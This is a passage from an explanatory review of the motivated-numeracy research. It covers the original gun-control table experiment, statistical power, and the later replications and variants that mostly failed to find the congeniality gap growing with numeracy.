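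| A sample of 2,355 | 2,355 | 2 points | 6 points | over 99% | 68% |

### Two ways to misread a small study

If the true effect were as large as the original estimate, a study like the one at Brown would miss it about 85% of the time. Its null result was therefore likely whether or not the effect exists, and is only weak evidence against it.

A reader's comment under Gelman's post describes a teaching example by the psychologists Rosenthal and Rosnow. One researcher tests 60 people and finds a significant difference (p = 0.03). Another repeats the study with 20 people, gets p = 0.25 and announces a failure to replicate. But the two differences are almost the same size, a little under 0.6 standard deviations. The second study supports the first, but it tested too few people for the difference to be significant.

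Unlike in this example, the Brown study's estimate of the interaction was close to zero. But its standard error was 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±22 points, so the data are compatible with no effect, with Kahan's effect of 10 points, with one twice as large and with an equally large effect in the other direction. Evidence of no effect requires a narrow range close to zero. An estimate of zero from 555 people would have a margin of ±8 points, which excludes an effect of 10 points but not one of 5. With 2,355 people the margin would be ±4, which excludes both. The null result that Stagnaro and colleagues later obtained from a large sample of Americans therefore needs to be weighed separately from the one at Brown.

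Significant results from small studies can also mislead, because they tend to overestimate the effect. With 555 people, only estimates above about 8 points reach significance. If the true d is 5 points, a study of this size will usually miss it, and any significant growth in the gap that it does find will be an overestimate. The significant estimates would average about 11 points, more than double the true value. With 2,355 people, they would average about 6.

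Kahan and colleagues' estimate of about 10 points is therefore what we'd expect to see in print whether the true effect were 5 points or 10, and we can't tell from their data which is true. A replication designed for 80% power to detect the published effect would recruit about 780 people for the political tables. If the true d is 5 points, it would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding the effect.

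### When most people can't do the task

A larger sample doesn't solve the floor problem. When few people can do a task, those few may account for the whole interaction, and the table with 223 in the corner misled most of the original participants.

Suppose that 10% of less numerate readers and 60% of more numerate readers can compare the proportions. Suppose also that all of these readers check the numbers when the quick answer displeases them, and half check when it pleases them. Everyone else takes the quick answer, which is wrong. The less numerate are then right 10% of the time when the correct answer is congenial and 5% when it is uncongenial, a gap of 5 points. The more numerate are right 60% and 30% of the time, a gap of 30 points. The gap is six times as large among the more numerate, although the people who can do the task are equally biased in both groups. On an easier task that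 90% of each group can do, the gap would be 45 points in both, and d would be zero.

Kahan and colleagues could accept all of this, since they claim that people use their skill selectively, which nobody can do without the skill. But on this account the gap grows with numeracy only when the less numerate can't do the task. We would then learn little from the experiment about evidence that most people can follow.

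The floor explains only part of the original result, though. In the example above, the less numerate partisans would have almost no gap, but in the original study they had a gap of 25 points. Some of them probably just chose their party's answer.

The floor also shrinks the useful part of the sample. In the original experiment, numeracy helped mainly near the top of the scale, and only about 55 of the 555 people who saw a gun table would have scored seven or more. Splitting them by politics and by version of the table leaves about 14 in each group. If researchers estimated the congeniality gap from those 55 people alone, its margin of error would be about ±26 points. The published margin at that score is narrower, at ±14 points, because the regression also uses everyone else's answers, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

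Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, suspect that the original problems were so hard that less numerate people guessed. They gave 1,202 people easier problems, and the gap didn't grow with numeracy. The format of the data may be part of the difficulty, since Yu and Opfer found that people were 75% more accurate reading the same kind of data on number lines than in tables.

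## What did the larger replications find?

Since 2021, three research teams have repeated the gun-control experiment with 1,000 to about 3,000 participants each. None found the general pattern that Kahan and colleagues reported, in which the congeniality gap grows with numeracy. The gap itself has replicated better, but it was smaller than the original in both replications that published enough figures for a comparison.

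All three teams preregistered their studies, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results. This limited their freedom to choose among the many reasonable ways to analyse these data. Researchers can define partisans differently, leave out independents or add a curved term for numeracy, and someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find an interaction. But preregistration doesn't make a study informative, and these three differ a lot in how much we can learn from them.

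### The largest replication

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, recruited about 3,000 people for a direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. They kept the skin-cream problem as the neutral comparison and analysed each version of the problem separately, using logistic regression to predict correct answers from numeracy, politics and their product. They found no general interaction between numeracy and politics.

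If half of the participants saw gun data, as in the original, the standard error of d (the growth in the gap per standard deviation of numeracy) would be about 2.6 points. With that precision, the study would detect the original 10-point effect 97% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. It would detect a 5-point effect only about half the time.

Other researchers describe the outcome differently. Stagnaro and colleagues list it among studies with mixed results. Yu and Opfer call the findings inconsistent in one place and count them as a failure to replicate in another. Persson's own group writes in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) that the replication failed to find evidence that numeracy makes politically motivated reasoning worse.

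These descriptions contradict each other less than they seem to, because the hypothesis predicts a pattern across two versions of the problem. As in the original regression, the coefficient on the interaction between numeracy and politics should be positive when the data show that the ban raises crime and negative when they show that it cuts crime.

An interaction in only one version isn't enough to show motivated numeracy, because it has other explanations. For example, a numeracy test might predict performance better for Democrats than for Republicans, perhaps because of who happened to sign up for the study. The interaction coefficients would then be negative in both versions, and one could by chance be statistically significant, even if nobody read the data selectively. Some researchers might call that result mixed and others a failure.

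### A null result from Mechanical Turk

Yu and Opfer's data contain this sort of pattern. They recruited 1,000 Americans between March and December 2021 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each of them a dollar. About half (496) saw gun data and the rest saw skin-cream data. Everyone saw the same data in a table and on number lines, some starting with the table and others with the number lines, but the main test used only the first answer. That test therefore included about 250 answers about guns based on a table like the original one.

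In the preregistered test, the combined effect of numeracy and politics did not differ significantly among the four versions (p = 0.234). To see how strongly the data supported the absence of this interaction, Yu and Opfer then calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much the data should change the odds that the interaction belongs in the model. It was 1.66 in favour of including the interaction. Someone who began at even odds would end up 62% confident that the interaction belongs in the model, so the data give no support to the claim that there is no interaction.

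But they don't support motivated numeracy either. Yu and Opfer describe the Bayes factor as anecdotal evidence for it, which is too generous, because the factor counts any difference among the versions, including differences in the wrong direction. They also ran the same regressions as Persson and colleagues on their own data. The next table shows their odds ratios for the two gun versions, converted to log-odds, beside the original coefficients.

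| Correct answer | Sign predicted by motivated numeracy | Kahan and colleagues | Yu and Opfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban raises crime | Positive | +0.21 | −0.37 |
| Ban cuts crime | Negative | −0.33 | −0.16 |

Yu and Opfer's only significant coefficient (−0.37) has the opposite sign from what motivated numeracy predicts. When the data showed that the ban raised crime, the answer that suits conservatives, conservatives' advantage shrank as numeracy rose.

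Half the difference between the two coefficients in each column is the part that depends on congeniality. It is +0.27 in the original and −0.10 (±0.20) in Yu and Opfer's data. Taken at face value, the second estimate excludes an effect as large as the original one. Numeracy also tended to help liberals more than conservatives in both versions, regardless of whether the answer was congenial.

However, the result is hard to take at face value because the more numerate participants did worse in two of the four versions. The next table gives the accuracy that Yu and Opfer's regressions imply for people of average politics who read a table. These figures assume that numeracy was measured in standard deviations, which fits the widths of the published intervals.

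| Correct answer | One standard deviation below average numeracy | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| Ban raises crime | 20% | 35% |
| Ban cuts crime | 71% | 53% |
| Cream makes rashes more likely to get worse | 9% | 49% |
| Cream makes rashes more likely to get better | 66% | 43% |

The less numerate participants mostly answered "decrease", whatever the data showed. On gun bans, they gave that answer 71% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The more numerate participants answered "decrease" less often, so they were more accurate when the right answer was "increase" and less accurate when it was "decrease". Averaged over the two gun versions, the less numerate were right 45% of the time and the more numerate 44%.

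The usual shortcuts can't explain this, because they lead to "increase" in one version and "decrease" in the other. Perhaps some participants clicked through without reading. In the article, "decrease" is the first of the two answers to the gun question, and someone who picks the first option on every screen would probably also do badly on the numeracy test. This is only a guess, but it would account for both tables.

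Whatever the cause, this greatly reduces the weight of the study. A researcher can't test whether people use their numerical skill selectively if their numeracy scores have no relation to how well they read the political data. In the original experiment, average accuracy on the gun tables, as estimated by the fitted model, rose from 39% at a numeracy score of three to 56% at a score of seven. Yu and Opfer's participants showed no similar rise. The same caution applies to the study's other finding, that the gap does grow with numeracy when prior beliefs rather than politics define the congenial answer.

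The timing of the preregistration is a smaller problem. Yu and Opfer registered their plan after they had collected and analysed 429 responses, over two-fifths of the data. Their registered hypothesis was that numeracy would amplify political bias, and the test failed. It is hard to see how early access to the data would have helped them get a result that contradicted their hypothesis. The timing would be a serious problem if they had reported the effect they predicted, since they could have built the plan around a pattern they had already noticed.

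Their data do contain a congeniality gap. The effect of politics on accuracy differed between the two gun versions (p < 0.001), in the expected direction. For people of average numeracy who read a table, the regressions imply a gap of about 15 points between partisans one standard deviation to the left and right of the average, compared with about 28 points in the original.

### A representative sample and five issues

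Stagnaro and colleagues ran the most informative of the three studies, or at least the one with the clearest published estimate. In January 2022 they surveyed 2,355 Americans online through AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organization NORC runs. The programme Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences funded the survey, and the size of its award set the sample size.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or increased taxation. Earlier testing had suggested that all five strongly divided Democrats and Republicans. Participants gave their own position on the issue, took a nine-item numeracy test, and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a relevant policy with cities that had not. The table used the same four numbers as the original study. Everyone saw political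 data, so the main test used four times as many answers as the original study had about guns.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their political identity (95% interval 5.2 to 13.5 points). More numerate people were also more accurate, but numeracy helped about as much when the result didn't suit their identity as when it did. The interaction between numeracy and whether the result suited their identity was 0.2 points per standard deviation of numeracy (p = 0.94).

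This conclusion held up under several checks. Adding demographic controls made no real difference, and neither did adding a squared term for numeracy, as Kahan and colleagues had done. The interaction was also close to zero for liberal Democrats (0.006) and conservative Republicans (−0.001) separately, so the overall average of zero was not the result of numeracy making one side more biased and the other less so.

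The estimate has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so it also rules out the original effect of about 10 points, which Ballarini and Sloman's null result could not do.

### Guns and taxes taken separately

The results for single issues are much less certain, because each issue had only about 470 participants. For gun control, the issue that matters for a direct replication, the interaction was −0.11 (p = 0.089), meaning the gap shrank by 11 points per standard deviation of numeracy. The gap was 19 points among people below the median on the numeracy test and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among people above it.

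The science comprehension thesis predicted this decline, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value implies a margin of about ±13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from a 24-point decline to a 2-point increase. Even if numeracy had no effect on the gap for any of the five issues, there would be a 38% chance of at least one p-value below 0.09. The gun-control data do suggest that the other four issues aren't masking the original result, because an increase of 10 points is outside the margin even for guns alone.

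The interaction leaned in the original direction only for taxation, and it wasn't significant there either (p = 0.069). The p-values for the other three issues were all above 0.3. Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that the interaction varied little among the issues. Two results of similar strength in opposite directions are roughly what we would expect from chance, though samples this small could also hide moderate differences between issues.

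### The objection about convenience samples

Kahan and Peters had argued that detecting motivated numeracy requires a large sample of typical Americans, and that others might have failed to find it because they used small convenience samples. This objection has some force against the Brown University study, whose students were almost all liberal. Mechanical Turk samples also lean more liberal and Democratic than the country as a whole, as Yu and Opfer acknowledge about their own.

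AmeriSpeak, by contrast, is a probability-based panel. NORC draws its members at random from a sampling frame designed to cover the national population, so people can't sign up because they enjoy surveys or want the money. Some people will refuse NORC's invitation, so the panel doesn't represent the country perfectly, but it should include people with little interest in politics or arithmetic, who rarely volunteer for psychology experiments.

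Stagnaro and colleagues also consulted one of the original researchers, who confirmed that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticisms. This was sensible, because a critic who looks hard enough after the fact can find something unusual about any sample. The objection about small, unrepresentative samples therefore can't explain this null result.

A defender of the hypothesis could still point to differences between the studies. Stagnaro and colleagues collected their data nine years after Kahan and colleagues, and their gun table seems to have concerned gun deaths instead of crime. Their tables may also have made the correct answer easier to reach by a shortcut. Kahan and colleagues reversed the correct answer by swapping the column headings, so both of the common shortcuts were always wrong. Stagnaro and colleagues write that they randomized the rows. If they moved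 the rows and left the headings alone, then in one version the cities with the policy would have the counts 107 and 21, and a participant who compared only those two numbers would reach the correct answer. That would weaken the link between numeracy and accuracy, and leave less room for the gap to grow.

None of these differences looks large enough to eliminate a 10-point effect. They also don't fit well with the broad claims people have made for the hypothesis. If highly numerate people use their skills to defend their side, the effect shouldn't depend on which half of a table comes first.

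### Figures that do not fit together

Several numbers in the article by Stagnaro and colleagues are inconsistent with each other. In this kind of model, an estimate should be at the midpoint of its 95% interval, but only the first estimate in this table is.

| Quantity | Printed estimate | Printed interval | Middle of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congeniality gap | 0.093 | 0.052 to 0.135 | 0.094 |
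| Effect of numeracy | 0.111 | 0.035 to 0.077 | 0.056 |
| Interaction | 0.002 | −0.04 to 0.0043 | −0.018 |
| Effect of numeracy, congenial answers | 0.111 | 0.099 to 0.317 | 0.208 |
| Effect of numeracy, uncongenial answers | 0.110 | 0.095 to 0.307 | 0.201 |

The interval for the interaction probably contains a misprint. If its upper limit is 0.043 rather than 0.0043, its midpoint is 0.0015 and its width is what we would expect from a sample of 2,355 people.

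The effect of numeracy is more awkward, because the printed interval doesn't contain the printed estimate. The two are probably on different scales. Researchers often divide a coefficient by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is about 0.5 here because answers are either right or wrong. Dividing 0.056 by 0.5 gives 0.112, almost exactly the printed estimate. The congeniality gap and the interaction would be unaffected, because the variables behind them also have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the two conversions cancel out.

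The last two intervals are consistent with this explanation if they come from the logistic version of the model, which uses log-odds. When accuracy is near 50%, log-odds coefficients of 0.208 and 0.201 both correspond to about 5 percentage points. On this reading, each standard deviation of numeracy raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points, not 11.

This reconstruction is only arithmetic, and Stagnaro and colleagues haven't confirmed it, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. In the strong form of the motivated numeracy effect, d is twice the average benefit of numeracy, or about 11 points on the lower figure and 22 on the higher one, and the data exclude both. Until someone checks the reconstruction against the deposited data, the lower figure is the safer estimate of how much numeracy helps people read political data.

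### How much room is left for a smaller effect?

Stagnaro and colleagues rule out an effect of the original size, but their gap was only a third as large as the original one, so perhaps motivated numeracy should shrink in proportion. In the original, a gap of about 28 points grew by about 10 points per standard deviation of numeracy, roughly a third of its size. If a gap of 9.3 points grew at the same rate, d would be a little over 3 points, which is just inside the range consistent with their data.

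This is the best case a defender can make from these data, but it is weak because the estimate is still almost exactly zero. A value of 3 is possible but not likely. It would also be a much less important effect, with a gap of about 12 or 13 points for readers one standard deviation above the average in numeracy and about 6 points for readers one standard deviation below. Detecting it would take a sample several times larger than any so far.

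Averaging the original estimate with that of Stagnaro and colleagues, giving more weight to the more precise one, gives about 2 points (±4). Even that is probably too high, because small studies that report a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The calculation is also crude, because the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Kahan and colleagues estimated the gap for people well to the left and right of the average, while Stagnaro and colleagues classified each result by whether it matched the participant's identity.

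A proper meta-analysis would reanalyse the answers from every study with the same definitions. Yu and Opfer called for one in 2024, but none seems to have appeared since. Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. This tally is a rough guide at best, because it gives a study of 55 students the same weight as a study of thousands, and many of the ten studies concerned other issues, such as refugees or COVID-19.

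Researchers have since studied the gap itself. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave 974 people in the United Kingdom a similar problem about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increases support for Islamic extremism. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, and people again did better when the correct answer suited their views. But they used numeracy only as a control variable and chose their sample size to detect the gap, not an interaction. Their experiment adds evidence that the gap exists but doesn't show whether it grows with numeracy.

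Gustafsson and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that numeracy seems to help people solve these problems without affecting their bias. They also list Persson and colleagues among the teams whose participants read political tables less accurately than neutral ones. The table below includes only studies that used the gun-control problem. Its last column covers the motivated numeracy effect, which is the growth of the gap as numeracy rises.

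| Study | Participants | Did the congeniality gap appear? | Did the gap grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues (the original) | 1,111 American adults, half of whom saw gun data | Yes, about 28 points | Yes, by about 10 points per standard deviation |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Yes, by their own account | Yes, by their own account |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 students, after exclusions | Yes, about 25 points | No, but the study was too small to detect it |
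| Persson and colleagues | About 3,000, preregistered | Lower accuracy on political tables than on neutral ones | Not in general |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 on Mechanical Turk, preregistered after 429 | Yes, about 15 points | No (p = 0.234), but numeracy didn't improve accuracy on the gun data |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, all five issues | 2,355 from a probability panel, preregistered | Yes, 9.3 points | No, 0.2 points per standard deviation (p = 0.94) |
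| Stagnaro and colleagues, gun control only | About 470 of the same people | Yes among the less numerate (19 points), not clearly among the more numerate (2 points) | No, it shrank by 11 points per standard deviation (p = 0.089) |

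## Do other issues, easier problems or payment change the result?

The motivated numeracy effect could be real but appear only on some issues, in some countries or when the arithmetic is hard enough. Researchers have tried many versions of the covariance task, changing the topic, the numbers, the help they gave and the reward for a right answer. Some of these changes shrank the congeniality gap a lot, but only one of the experiments described below, from Australia, clearly reported a gap that grew with numeracy.

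### Other issues in other countries

Nurse and Grant (2020) gave 504 Australian adults data about the risks of climate change. They report that highly numerate people interpreted the data to fit their attitudes, as Kahan and colleagues had found for gun control.

The sample was small for measuring this effect. In a note, Nurse and Grant cite other researchers' estimate that a replication needs at least 1,036 people for 95% power. If half of their participants saw climate data, the standard error of d (the growth in the gap per standard deviation of numeracy) was about 6 points. A study of that size would detect a true effect of 10 points about a third of the time, and only estimates above 12 points would reach significance. So the published effect is probably larger than the true one.

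Nurse and Grant also made a positive result easier to get by dropping one of their two skin-cream versions. In that version, supporters of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, seemed to read the neutral data in a partisan way. Nurse and Grant thought this might be a fluke, or a sign that skin cream isn't a neutral topic for some Australians, and they kept the version that looked more like earlier researchers' neutral results. That is understandable, but a partisan gap on a neutral topic suggests that the political results are noisy too.

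They also chose between statistical models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs how well a model fits against how many terms it has. With 504 people, AIC keeps one extra term, such as an interaction, if its p-value is below about 0.16, while the main alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), requires a p-value below about 0.01. None of this shows that the Australian result is wrong, but the result is weak evidence that the effect is more likely to appear with climate change as the topic or in Australia.

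In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,015 adults in Sweden to interpret data on refugees and crime. They compared people who saw themselves mainly in national terms with people who saw themselves mainly in global terms. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, 69.3% of participants were right when the correct answer suited their worldview, compared with 50.5% when it didn't. This 19-point gap did not grow with numeracy. If half of the participants saw refugee data, the study had about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points, so the null result is only modest evidence that numeracy doesn't widen the gap.

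Thérèse Lind told Linköping University (2019) that the results suggested motivated reasoning is intuitive rather than a conscious effort to make information fit one's worldview. If so, numeracy would matter much less than in Kahan and colleagues' account, where the bias works through deliberate calculation.

Connor and colleagues recruited people registered as British or Dutch and gave them a table about whether stricter entry rules made recent immigrants more or less radicalized. They replaced the left-right score with two scales measuring attitudes to hierarchy and to group solidarity. The congeniality gap was significant on both scales (p = 0.03 and 0.04), but it did not grow significantly with numeracy on either (p = 0.72 and 0.87).

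This null result is weak both because the sample was small and because the numeracy test could barely distinguish good readers of data from excellent ones. The test had only seven questions, and the average score was 5.4. In the original experiment, numeracy began to help mainly near the top of the scale. Here, participants who scored above the average read the tables correctly 46% of the time, compared with 40% for those below it.

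Connor and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they had reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, because they used that name for the gap itself. This looser use of the term probably explains part of why they listed three earlier successful replications by independent teams, while Stagnaro and colleagues later counted only one, the Australian study.

### Masks, lockdowns and vaccines

The pandemic gave researchers new partisan disputes to study. *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2021) examined one of them, mask mandates. In February 2021, the researchers screened 1,665 Americans for their views on mandates and invited equal numbers from each point on a seven-point scale, from extreme opposition to extreme support. Hardly any Democrats opposed mandates, so the researchers recruited mostly Republicans, who made up 331 of the final 417 participants.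 The study therefore compares people who disagree about mandates but mostly belong to the same party.

Each participant read two invented studies with equally strong evidence, one in which mask mandates in schools reduced infections and one in which they increased them. Participants rated each study from 1 (mandates increase infections) to 6 (mandates decrease them). Someone who answers 5 for the first study should answer 2 for the second, and any other answer counts as a bias for or against masks.

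Participants leaned towards their own view. Each step towards supporting mandates raised the pro-mask bias by 0.36 points for people of average numeracy, about 0.27 for people one standard deviation above average and about 0.45 for people one standard deviation below. More numerate people were, if anything, less swayed by their attitudes, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.082).

This null result is informative despite the small sample, because everyone read both tables and the researchers could measure each person's bias directly. At the upper end of the 95% interval, the influence of attitude grows by about 5% of its average size for each standard deviation of numeracy, compared with about a third in the original experiment. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an attitude to masks differs from loyalty to a party, and that Republicans who read about masks had no opposing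 party to resist.

Hutmacher and colleagues went further and concluded that higher numeracy reduces bias, but they based this on a second score that ignores the direction of the bias. Careless answers also raise this score. A participant who ticks 6 both times gets the maximum, whether they strongly favour masks or just want to finish quickly. Less numerate people may have scored higher because they answered more erratically rather than because they were more biased.

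Maguire and colleagues ran a larger pandemic experiment in October 2020, but it can't show whether numeracy widens the congeniality gap, because they found no gap. Each participant read a skin-cream table and a table on one of five COVID-19 topics. Four topics were political: lockdowns, masks, a vaccine and hydroxychloroquine (a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment). The fifth, symptoms, was meant to be neutral. The 1,114 Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every table (p = 0.99). Across the four political topics combined, the odds of a correct answer were practically the same whether or not it suited the participant's party (odds ratio 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.05).

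If the gap is zero at average numeracy but d is positive, more numerate people favour their own party's answer and less numerate people favour the other party's, which no theory predicts. Kahan and colleagues would expect the gap to grow with numeracy only on topics where the answer threatens the reader's group, and the absence of a gap suggests that these tables didn't threaten either group. Both supporters and critics of the hypothesis would therefore expect d to be zero here, and the estimate was close to zero (odds ratio 1.05, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.37). Numeracy was also unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, so there was no skill for participants to use selectively.

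Maguire and colleagues may have found no gap because they misjudged which result Republicans would welcome. They treated a table showing that masks increase infections as congenial to Republicans. But when Hutmacher and colleagues screened their first 350 people a few months later, only 30% of the Republicans opposed mask mandates. If most Republicans in the earlier sample also accepted masks, Maguire and colleagues mislabeled many of the answers, which would hide a real gap.

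### Easier tables

Baker and colleagues varied the difficulty of the tables by giving each participant six problems at one of three levels. Two problems had a correct answer that suited liberals, two had one that suited conservatives and two were neutral. The political topics were gun control, the Obamacare health care law, automatic enrolment in welfare and human-caused climate change.

Their skin-cream tables show how the levels differed.

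| Version | Used the cream: better / worse | Didn't use it: better / worse | Recovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (with totals) | 20 / 10 | 15 / 15 | 67% and 50% |
| Difficult (without totals) | 25 / 7 | 32 / 18 | 78% and 64% |

People did better on the easier tables, and more numerate people did better at every level of difficulty. Participants were also more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. This gap was about the same size for easy and hard tables, and for more and less numerate people.

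This doesn't quite test the original idea. Both common shortcuts failed on the original tables, but comparing the top two cells always gave the right answer in Baker and colleagues' tables, which they describe as an oversight. In the difficult table above, those cells show 25 people who got better and 7 who got worse, which correctly suggests that the cream works. Their participants also found even the difficult tables easier than the original ones, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a table misleads most readers.

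It does show that the gap survives when the problem is easy. That would be surprising if partisans went wrong only by stopping at a misleading first impression, because here the first impression was usually correct. Some participants must have let their views override the answer in front of them, or reported something other than what they read in the table.

### Help with the arithmetic

Even with easier numbers, readers still have to work out which ones to compare. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants the problem about Muslim prayer rooms and Islamic extremism, then gave them the same problem again with some of that work done for them. In the first experiment, a text showed how to calculate the percentages and gave the results. In the second, with 1,004 new participants, the table showed the percentages next to the counts, so readers only had to compare, for example, 75% with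 84%.

The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for authority, tradition and conservative morals. A finding that more generous prayer-room rules increased extremism was congenial to high scorers, and a finding that they decreased it was congenial to low scorers. The next table gives the share of correct answers. For the second attempt in the first experiment, the figures come from the published averages over both attempts.

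| Group and correct answer | Before the text | After the text | Before the percentages | After the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, extremism decreased (congenial) | 71% | 75% | 66% | 87% |
| Low scorers, extremism increased (uncongenial) | 52% | 61% | 47% | 74% |
| High scorers, extremism increased (congenial) | 54% | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| High scorers, extremism decreased (uncongenial) | 31% | 47% | 31% | 62% |
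| Average congeniality gap | 21 points | 11 points | 26 points | 8 points |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the text reduced the bias only slightly and that the percentages reduced it substantially. The reduction was statistically significant only in the second experiment, which supports this conclusion. But the text cut the gap by about half, and each figure in the table comes from only about 40 people. The percentages clearly improved accuracy more than the text did, but the evidence that they also reduced bias more is weaker than "slightly" and "substantially" suggest.

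The most striking change was among high scorers who saw uncongenial data, whose accuracy doubled from 31% to 62% when they were given percentages. High scorers' accuracy on congenial data stayed at 64%. So most high scorers would accept an unwelcome result when the comparison was obvious.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the problem twice and no group repeated it without help. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the study could also underestimate the improvement, since some people may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent.

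Numeracy did not widen the gap in the first experiment, but only 165 of the people analyzed had seen the prayer-room problem, so the analysis could have detected only a very large effect. Over both attempts, highly numerate participants read 88.5% of the skin-cream tables correctly but only 68.3% of the prayer-room tables. The least numerate read 40.8% of the skin-cream tables and 47.0% of the prayer-room tables correctly, a difference that wasn't significant. This pattern looks at first like motivated numeracy. It was weaker in the second experiment, where the highly numerate fell from 85.4% to 75.4%.

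So a political topic lowered accuracy among people who were good with numbers and made little difference to the rest. Numerate readers who ignore unwelcome data could produce this pattern. But then the highly numerate should also have had a wider gap between congenial and uncongenial answers, and the researchers found no such interaction. The less numerate were also already close to guessing, so they had much less accuracy to lose.

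Connor and colleagues tried to help participants in a different way, by having them research the topic for ten minutes before they saw the table. Participants used either their usual search methods or rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.53). No group skipped the research, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but the 40% accuracy on the immigration table doesn't suggest that it helped much.

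### Payment for correct answers

In most of these experiments, participants received a fixed fee, such as the $1.70 that Maguire and colleagues paid, and lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Some may have used their answers to express their politics. *Motivated responding in studies of factual learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2018) tested this in three studies about firearms regulation by offering randomly chosen participants a small payment for accurately reporting what the data showed.

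Payment reduced the congeniality gap, so part of the original gap came from people who had understood an unwelcome table and reported the other answer anyway. But participants who had an incentive to report uncongenial results also became more biased when they judged how credible those results were, so they could report a table correctly and still not believe it.

Misreporting of this kind could produce a motivated numeracy effect by itself, because only people who have worked out the right answer can knowingly hold it back, and numerate people work it out more often. Suppose that 20% of less numerate readers and 60% of more numerate readers find the answer, and that a quarter of them report the opposite when they dislike it. Misreporting then lowers the share of correct answers on unwelcome data by 5 points among the less numerate and 15 points among the more numerate. The gap between welcome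 and unwelcome data is therefore 10 points wider among the more numerate, even though they understood the unwelcome data as well as the welcome data.

If that is what happened in 2013, paying participants should shrink both the gap and its growth. Khanna and Sood's main result concerns only the size of the gap, so it doesn't test this prediction. But it does mean that an experiment without payment can't show whether numerate partisans misread a table or misreport it.

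### Does any condition predict the effect?

The next table summarizes the modified experiments. Its last column shows what happened to the congeniality gap as numeracy rose.

| Study | Issue and participants | Was there a congeniality gap? | Effect of numeracy on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and Grant | Climate change, 504 Australians | Yes | Widened it |
| Lind and colleagues | Refugees and crime, 1,015 Swedes | Yes, 19 points | None found |
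| Connor and colleagues | Immigration, 746 people, mostly British | Yes | None found |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | Mask mandates, 417 Americans, mostly Republicans | Yes | None found, leaning towards narrowing it |
| Maguire and colleagues | COVID-19, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans | No | No gap to widen |
| Baker and colleagues | Four issues at three levels of difficulty, 1,202 Americans | Yes, at every level | None found |
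| Gustafsson and colleagues | Prayer rooms, 974 and 1,004 people in the UK | Yes, smaller with help | None found in an exploratory test |

No condition clearly explains why the results differ. Baker and colleagues included climate change among their topics and found no widening of the gap across their political problems. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either, because Stagnaro and colleagues used the original four numbers and found no widening. Something about Australians might matter, but a single study can't show that. Gustafsson and colleagues cite a 2022 work by Strömbäck and colleagues as an exception to the general failure to replicate, so the Australian study may not be the only exception.

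The one success among the ten independent studies that Stagnaro and colleagues counted could also be due to chance. If the true effect is zero, each study has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Journals prefer positive results, so a reader is even more likely to come across such a study. A small real effect would produce a similar result. If d were 5 points and each study had a power of 10% to 20%, we would expect one or two successes.

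The count is weaker evidence against an effect as large as the original. If each study had a 50% chance of detecting such an effect, ten studies would produce at most one success only 1% of the time. But if the three studies with mixed results are counted as successes, the total is four, and four or fewer would happen 38% of the time. The ten studies also aren't fully independent, because Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög of Linköping University both worked on the Swedish refugee study, the COVID-19 study and the largest gun-control replication. The case against a 10-point effect therefore depends much more on the large samples than on the number of failures.

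Showing that an effect depends on the issue takes more people than showing that it exists. Comparing d on two issues means subtracting one uncertain estimate from another, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. To detect a difference of 10 points with 80% power, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each issue. Stagnaro and colleagues had about 470. Testing whether the effect is real for climate change but not for refugees, or in Australia but not in Sweden, would take more than 3,000 people in total, all doing the same task.

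## What explains the bias that does replicate?

Nearly all the experiments on the covariance task found a congeniality gap, whatever they found about numeracy. The gap was about 28 points in the original and about 9 in the representative American sample. Researchers disagree about its cause, and the four current explanations predict different things about how the gap changes with numeracy and what should remove it.

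| Explanation | What the reader does | Gap as numeracy rises | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group identity | Reads the table so as to stay in line with the group | Grows, according to Kahan | A topic on which no group has a position |
| Prior belief | Trusts what they already thought over an unfamiliar table | Shrinks, as their arithmetic gets more reliable | Comparing people with the same beliefs |
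| Congenial guessing | Can't solve the problem and picks the answer they like | Shrinks, as fewer people need to guess | Letting people say they don't know |
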